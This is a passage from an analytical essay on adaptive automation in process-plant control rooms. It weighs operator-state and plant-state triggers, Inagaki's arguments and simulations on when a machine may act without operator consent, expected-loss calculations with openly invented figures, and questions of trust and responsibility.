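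Operators usually work in crews, but all these experiments measured individuals. When one operator is overloaded, a colleague may already be helping, and the computer could take a task from the wrong person. If the computer monitors three operators and acts when any of them is flagged, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each operator becomes about 14 per cent for the crew, assuming independent errors. Requiring two flags out of three would cut that to less than 1 per cent, but the system would then miss a single overloaded operator, even one with the critical task.

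Privacy is a further objection. A continuous record of an operator's brain and heart activity could reveal fatigue, illness or a bad night's sleep. Managers might want it when they decide on promotions, and investigators would want it after an accident. A company could promise to process the signals in the control room and delete them at once, but then engineers could not use them to find out why a take-over went wrong.

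Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, employees may feel unable to refuse to take part. Acceptance also matters for performance. In the spacecraft-cabin experiment described earlier, people whose automation reacted to their own lapses reported more anxiety, and anxiety is one reason these signals are hard to interpret.

### Measuring the plant instead

Many of these difficulties disappear if the trigger depends on the state of the plant. The methanol tank rule described earlier acts when danger is near and nobody has touched the valve, whether the operator is overloaded, distracted or out of the room. It works for one operator or a crew, and it needs no physiological measurements or calibration for each person. At Milford Haven, the alarm rate alone was enough to show overload.

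The plant's condition may predict failure better than the operator's condition does. At the simulated formaldehyde plant, a rule that gave the machine control in every alarm flood would have been justified about two-thirds of the time for people with on-screen procedures.

Plant triggers also have weaknesses. A false pressure reading would mislead the operator and make the trigger respond wrongly. A rule that activates when a valve is left untouched would not activate if the operator was making the wrong adjustment, and it might override an operator who had a good reason to wait. The plant's state cannot show that an operator's attention has drifted on a quiet night, because nothing has happened yet.

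A designer could use both kinds of trigger. Suppose a plant rule selects 100 of the 1,000 upsets in the earlier example, including 40 of the 50 in which the operator would fail. The table compares three ways of deciding when the machine should take over, using the detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity.

| Trigger | Needed take-overs | Unneeded take-overs | Failures missed |
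|---|---|---|---|
| Operator detector alone | 45 | 48 | 5 |
| Plant rule alone | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Both must agree | 36 | 3 | 14 |

Requiring both removes nearly all the unneeded take-overs but misses more of the failures. It would probably do less well in practice, because the plant rule selects difficult upsets, in which operators who are coping also show signs of strain. Aricò and colleagues report that one earlier study combined brain signals with measures of traffic. Its four air traffic controllers thought they performed better with the adaptive system, but the difference was not statistically significant.

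The plant rule is the better place to start because engineers can test it on thousands of simulated upsets before asking anyone to wear a sensor. They could then record operators' sensor signals during simulator training, without using the signals to control anything, and check whether they reveal failures that the plant rule misses.

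## Should the machine wait for consent when time is short?

Once a trigger has fired, an AI system can ask the operator for permission or act by itself. Many designers would have it ask, following the principle of human-centred automation, which holds that the human must keep final authority over the machine. The protection system is already an exception to this principle, but it acts only at fixed limits, whereas an AI system would act earlier and on its own diagnosis.

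Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues that the machine must sometimes act without the operator's consent because consent would come too late. On the ten-level scale, human-centred automation stops at level 5, where the machine acts only if the operator approves. Inagaki thinks that safety can require level 6, where the operator can only veto the machine's action, or higher.

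### The argument for acting unasked

*Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (Inagaki, 2003) builds on Rouse's 1988 point that a person who has time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it. The people who most need help are therefore the least able to ask for it or approve it.

Inagaki (2001), in *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, compares the operator to a manager in a crisis that threatens the whole organisation. The manager's capable subordinates analyse the problem and propose solutions, but wait for the manager to approve each one before acting. The manager is also capable, but can't keep up and wants them to act without waiting. The comparison suits software with a long record of being right, but an operator might prefer to approve each action if the software is new.

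Under Inagaki's alternative, situation-adaptive autonomy, final authority can pass between person and machine as the situation changes when safety is at stake. This goes further than adaptive automation, which moves tasks and could still require the operator's permission for each move. Inagaki's example is a system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It first warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does so sharply, it does nothing more. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and pulls up.

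A machine that acts without consent can still be doing what the operator wants. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, with its speed brakes extended when a ground warning sounded. The pilot pulled up at maximum thrust but forgot to retract the brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Similarly, an operator might open the nitrogen valve fully to raise the methanol tank's pressure but forget the pump that is lowering it. A computer that slowed the pump would help the operator raise the pressure.

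Inagaki would allow such emergency actions if the operator had approved them beforehand, much as Aegis commanders choose their rules before combat. Advance approval removes much of the conflict with human-centred automation. However, operators can give informed approval only to actions in situations that somebody has foreseen.

### A decision on the runway

Inagaki's best-developed mathematical example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should brake. Above it, the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing, because the aircraft might run off the end of the runway if the pilot braked. The pilot has only a second or two to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start braking.

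*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) compares the expected loss when an automated system decides with the expected loss when a pilot does. It assumes that the sensor sometimes gives a false alert and that the pilot may judge an alert true, judge it false, or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates follows a policy of either trusting or distrusting the alert. Mistakes can lead to an unnecessary stop, an unnecessary emergency landing, or an overrun, each with its own loss.

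| When the alert comes | Result of the comparison | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot's expected loss is never higher than the machine's | Pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still brake in time | Either may have the lower loss | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the machine can still brake in time | Either may have the lower loss | Depends on the situation |
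| So close to V1 that neither can brake in time | The machine's expected loss is never higher than the pilot's | Machine |

The proof shows that under these assumptions no fixed rule about authority is best at every speed. This supports Inagaki's view that neither the human nor the machine should always make the decision.

The last row supports automatic control less strongly than it seems to. When neither the pilot nor the machine can brake in time, the right decision is to take off, and the pilot does worse because they may brake by mistake. The alert reads "Engine failure", so the pilot has to work out whether to stop, as they should before V1, or go, as they should after it. Inagaki also proved that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" would make the losses in that row equal. A supporter of human-centred automation could fairly conclude that designers should improve the display before they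 take authority away from the pilot.

Inagaki and two colleagues tested this with take-offs in a flight simulator. A clearer display helped people decide correctly, but some runway overruns still happened when people had full authority. None happened when the computer could take over and continue the take-off. A plant upset is harder for the machine because a take-off has two options and a known deadline, while an AI system in a control room would have to estimate the deadline and choose among many actions.

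### Comparing the expected losses

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a more general method, which compares the expected value of leaving a failure to a person with that of leaving it to a machine. The designer needs to know the probability of a failure, how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions.

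A simple rule for take-overs follows from the same inputs. Suppose an alert has sounded and the possible response is to shut the plant down. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, *H* the cost of the harm if nobody responds correctly in time, and *F* the cost of a needless shutdown. The machine responds correctly to a real hazard with probability *q*ₘ and the operator with probability *q*ₕ. If there is no hazard, they shut down needlessly with probabilities *f*ₘ and *f*ₕ. The expected losses are

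operator: *p*(1 − *q*ₕ)*H* + (1 − *p*)*f*ₕ*F*

machine: *p*(1 − *q*ₘ)*H* + (1 − *p*)*f*ₘ*F*.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the machine should act at once when

*p*(*q*ₘ − *q*ₕ)*H* > (1 − *p*)(*f*ₘ − *f*ₕ)*F*.

The left side is the extra harm the machine prevents, and the right side is the cost of its extra needless shutdowns.

The figures in this example are invented. Three alerts in ten are real, so *p* is 0.3. The machine shuts down the process at every alert, so *f*ₘ is 1, and it succeeds in time in 95 per cent of real cases. The operator shuts down the process needlessly after 20 per cent of false alerts. The harm would cost 1,000 and a needless shutdown 100. If the operator has little time and responds correctly to only 60 per cent of real hazards, *q*ₕ is 0.60. The left side is then 0.3 × 0.35 × 1,000 = 105 and the right side is 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56, so the machine should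 act. If the operator has more time and *q*ₕ rises to 0.90, the left side falls to 15 and the machine should wait. The two sides are equal when *q*ₕ is about 0.76.

A designer could turn that figure into a time limit. If simulator tests showed that 60 per cent of operators respond correctly within two minutes, 76 per cent within three and 90 per cent within five, the machine should act at once whenever the plant is less than about three minutes from harm.

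The rule is a simplification. It leaves out the cost of shutting down when the hazard is real, which would lower the 105 to 94.5 in this example. It also leaves out the effect of repeated take-overs on operators' skill and attention, and the extra work of watching a computer that has the authority to act. It treats waiting as final, although a computer that waits can check the plant again 30 seconds later and act then.

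The size of *F*, the loss from a needless action, matters as much as the time available. If the machine only slowed a pump, *F* might be 10 instead of 100. The right side would fall to 5.6, and the machine should act even when the operator would respond correctly 90 per cent of the time. So a machine may be right to take a small, reversible step without consent in a situation where it should not shut down the plant without consent.

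### Ask first, allow a veto, or act and report

A designer has three main options. The computer can act only after the operator approves (level 5), act unless the operator vetoes it (level 6), or act and then report (level 7). In 1997 Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is doing as it acts. The operator can't stop the action beforehand but is less likely to be surprised by it.

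To extend the invented figures to a veto, suppose the operator cancels half of the needless shutdowns and 5 per cent of the necessary ones. Waiting for the veto reduces the machine's chance of shutting down in time from 95 to 90 per cent in a slow upset and to 80 per cent in a fast one.

| Design | Real hazards handled in time | False alerts that cause a shutdown | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
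| Ask first | 60% | 20% | 134 |
| Veto, slow upset | 85.5% | 50% | 78.5 |
| Veto, fast upset | 76% | 50% | 107 |
| Act, then report | 95% | 100% | 85 |

The veto is the best design in the slow upset because it lets the operator catch some of the machine's mistakes, and the delay does little harm. In the fast upset, the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of the operator's corrections.

Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, found a similar pattern in a computer simulation of driving. A car with automatic distance control follows another at 100 kilometres an hour. After a hundred ordinary slow-downs, the car in front brakes too hard for the normal automatic braking to handle. The table shows collisions in 5,000 simulated trips for drivers who grew complacent fairly quickly and were alarmed by one in ten of the earlier slow-downs.

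| Design | Cars 80 metres apart | Cars 50 metres apart |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only (level 4) | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alert, then automatic braking if the driver has not responded after two seconds (level 6) | 0 | 1,280 |
| Alert and automatic braking together (level 6.5) | 0 | 0 |

The two-second wait did no harm at 80 metres but made the automatic brake nearly useless at 50. A shorter wait might not help, since a driver can hardly hear an alert, understand it and brake within one second. However, the simulated computer never mistook a safe situation for a dangerous one, so the simulation could not measure how well waiting prevents needless stops.

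With only an alert, drivers who grew complacent more slowly had 19 collisions at 50 metres, compared with 1,280 among the more complacent drivers who had the two-second backup. The backup could therefore cause more collisions than it prevents if people relax sooner because they know the machine will step in. Inagaki and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that immediate braking prevented every collision, however complacent the driver was.

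The veto did better in a nuclear simulation. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled an operator and a computer responding to a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets water leak out of the reactor's cooling system. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for the tasks involved in closing off a pipe, one part of the emergency procedure, and allowed for unreliable people and machines. Level 6, the veto, had the shortest expected completion time. Inagaki's 2003 account reports the lowest workload at level 7, but his 2001 article reports it at level 6. Real operators may find a veto more demanding than a model predicts, since the students in the NRC's experiment felt more time pressure at level 6 than at level 5.

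A veto also depends on the operator noticing the announcement. Inagaki once drove a car with a lane-keeping system on an expressway near Tokyo, gripping the wheel like a tense driver. The computer classified him as not steering actively and announced by voice that it would hand the steering back in a few seconds, but he didn't catch the message. It treated his silence as consent and handed back the steering, and at the next gentle curve the car went straight on and crossed the lane boundary.

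In a control room, an operator in an alarm flood could easily miss an announcement in the same way. If the computer then adds nitrogen to the tank, missing the announcement is probably harmless. If it hands control of the tank back to an operator who hasn't heard, nobody is controlling the pressure. A veto design is therefore much safer for take-overs than for hand-backs, which should wait until the operator confirms.

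### When the operator is doing the wrong thing

In the cases so far, the operator has been too slow. A machine might also detect that the operator is about to do something dangerous, such as cutting back the emergency injection, as the crew did at Three Mile Island. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse both situations with examples from driving and ask whether the machine should warn or act.

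When a person has failed to act, a warning prevents an accident only if the machine detects both the danger and the failure to act, and the person then responds in time. Automatic action requires only the two detections. If the machine detects 95 per cent of dangers and 98 per cent of failures to act, and people respond in time to 70 per cent of warnings, warnings prevent about 65 per cent of accidents and automatic action about 93 per cent. Both make the same number of mistakes in safe situations, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning is only annoying.

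Another advantage of automatic action is that the machine can collect information until the last moment when acting would still work. A warning has to come earlier, when the evidence is weaker, to give the operator time to react. The machine could do both, warning the operator as soon as the tank's pressure looks doubtful and acting only when it is nearly too late.

A machine can use hard protection, which blocks a person's action completely, or soft protection, which the person can override. If a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car, soft protection might stiffen the steering wheel but let a determined driver turn it. In a plant, the computer might make the operator hold a button for five seconds before an emergency pump stops. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also does the most harm when the machine is wrong, because the person can't correct it.

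Three Mile Island shows how difficult the choice is. The operators were confident that the reactor had plenty of water, so they might well have held the button for five seconds. Hard protection would have kept the pumps running, but it would also have prevented operators from stopping the injection when continuing would make the plant unsafe, which the NRC's later instructions allowed.

A machine that resists the operator can also cause an accident. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, and the autopilot began to raise the nose. The pilot wanted to land and pushed the nose down, but didn't cancel the mode correctly. The autopilot countered the push as if it were a disturbance, the pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. In a control room, if a computer and an operator respond differently to the tank's pressure,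 their adjustments to the nitrogen valve and the pump could similarly counteract each other. A machine with authority to act must at least make it obvious that it is acting and, if overriding is allowed, give the operator one simple way to stop it.

In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection, which could block a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did and the computer never misjudged the situation. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they can't do or have failed to do, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want.

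### A simulated plant, and trust

In *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks* (2000), Moray, Inagaki and Itoh studied people dealing with urgent faults in a simulated plant, a setting closer to the control room than that of the take-off studies. Inagaki wrote in a 2001 article that this work and the take-off studies showed that level 6 or higher is indispensable for safety. The evidence does not support that claim for plants in general. A simulation can show that waiting for consent is dangerous for particular faults with particular deadlines, but a plant with slower faults could still be safe at level 5.

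In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999), the same three researchers, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, examined whether people would accept such a machine. People trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, and less after it made a mistake. Their trust also fell when they disagreed with it, even if it was right. When the automation took safety actions without letting them intervene, their trust held steady if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly but not completely reliable.

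No AI system in a real plant will be completely reliable, so its designers should expect trust to fall after take-overs that operators could not stop. Some of that loss would be justified because the machine had made a mistake. But operators may also lose trust because they misunderstood a correct action, and they may then try to disable the machine, as operators at American reactors got used to stopping the emergency injection. Itoh and colleagues conclude that operators need good situation awareness to accept this kind of automation. It is therefore important to explain each take-over afterwards, when there is time.

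### Unfamiliar events

The result is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it, which are hardest to estimate in unfamiliar events. The table starts from the example in which time is short and the operator responds correctly to 60 per cent of real hazards, and changes one figure at a time.

| Figure changed | Extra harm prevented | Cost of extra needless shutdowns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
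| None | 105 | 56 | Act |
| Chance that the hazard is real: 10% instead of 30% | 35 | 72 | Wait |
| Machine's chance of responding correctly: 70% instead of 95% | 30 | 56 | Wait |
| Cost of the harm: 10,000 instead of 1,000 | 1,050 | 56 | Act |

Whether the machine should wait for consent depends on how often it would handle a fault correctly, and a designer who has never seen the fault can't know whether that is 95 or 70 per cent of the time. If the machine would respond correctly in only half of the real cases, it would do worse than the operator, and a more serious hazard would be a stronger reason to wait.

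The lack of good figures is a serious problem for AI systems in particular. When engineers can foresee a fast and dangerous fault, they can usually have simple protective equipment handle it, as the 30-minute rule for nuclear plants requires. Many of the events left for an AI system to handle are therefore ones for which good figures don't exist.

Inagaki insists that only quantitative analysis can settle who should have authority, and this is partly right even when the figures are uncertain. Waiting for consent also depends on uncertain figures, because it assumes that the operator is likely enough to respond in time. In an unfamiliar event, the operator may be no better than the machine at diagnosing the problem. But the uncertainty is still a reason to limit what the machine may do without consent. A designer can test the rule with the most pessimistic and most optimistic plausible figures.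 If the machine should act in both cases, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If it should act in only one, it could take a low-risk step that allows more time, such as slowing the pump, and request consent before doing anything more.

### Who is responsible after a take-over

One of the better arguments for human-centred automation is that it keeps authority and responsibility with the same person. Suppose the computer takes over the tank against the operator's judgement, and the tank explodes. If the rules still make the operator responsible for the plant, the operator may take the blame for a decision they did not make and could not reverse.

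Inagaki and Sheridan reply that human authority can be just as unfair. An operator with full authority but only a few seconds to use it has no real control over the result. They think it unwise to blame that operator for an accident just because the rules gave them full authority to prevent it. On this view, requiring consent mainly ensures that there is someone to blame, and doesn't protect the operator, when there is too little time to decide.

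They are right about that, but they don't say who should be responsible instead. Candidates include the company that built the AI system, the managers who set its limits, and the engineers who tested it. Law and regulation were slow to answer this question for cars. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Inagaki (2011) says in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that automatic intervention is not fully compatible with the convention. In Japan, emergency braking systems were designed to soften collisions instead of avoiding them, because regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention.

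Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on an emergency brake in this way. The brake acts so rarely that they seldom see it work, and so briefly that leaving the braking to it would risk their lives without giving them any useful free time. The argument is weaker for a control room, where a take-over may last ten minutes and free the operator for other urgent work. An operator who has seen many successful take-overs also has good reason to rely on the next one.

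A veto can make responsibility look clearer than it is, and the European oversight rules described earlier do not solve this problem. If the computer announces an action and the operator doesn't object within 30 seconds, the plant's log will record the action as allowed by the operator. The operator may have agreed, or may have been reading other alarms and never seen the message. To tell which, investigators would need a record of what was on the operator's screens, how many other alarms were sounding, and whether the operator had acknowledged the announcement before the computer acted.
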